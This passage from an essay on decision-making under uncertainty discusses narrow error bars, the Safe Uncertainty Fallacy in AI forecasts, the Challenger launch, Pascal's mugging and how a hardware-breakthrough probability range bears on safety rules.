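But extending the trend with narrow error bars also commits the forecaster to a probability of about four in a billion, which has much less support than 5%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a similar mistake by critics of AI forecasts, who reason that because a model might be wrong, they can go on believing that nothing unusual will happen. It calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. The model could be wrong in either direction, so uncertainty about it can't justify confidence in the ordinary outcome.

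*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the practical case using the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and drawn from expert opinion, but people still have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice.

Another worry is that small probabilities will dominate every decision. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging: someone promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A 5% chance of a hardware breakthrough is also far from tiny, and the breakthrough's effect is limited to a factor of ten. Ord and colleagues add that an act with no plausible way of causing a disaster, such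 as dropping a pencil, is about as likely to prevent one, so the expected effects cancel out. New hardware, by contrast, has a plausible way of lowering prices, and computing per dollar rose far above its trend after 1985.

The sceptic's best point is that nobody can tell 4% from 6% on this evidence. A forecaster should therefore try the whole plausible range and see whether the decision changes. In the example of the safety rules, officials who trust the narrow band should pay for the replacement rule only if they think a breakthrough has at least a 4% chance. Their decision therefore depends on whether the chance is 3% or 5%, which the evidence can't settle, and their advisers should tell them so. Officials who use the basic interval should pay for the rule whether the chance of a breakthrough is 10%, 1% or zero.
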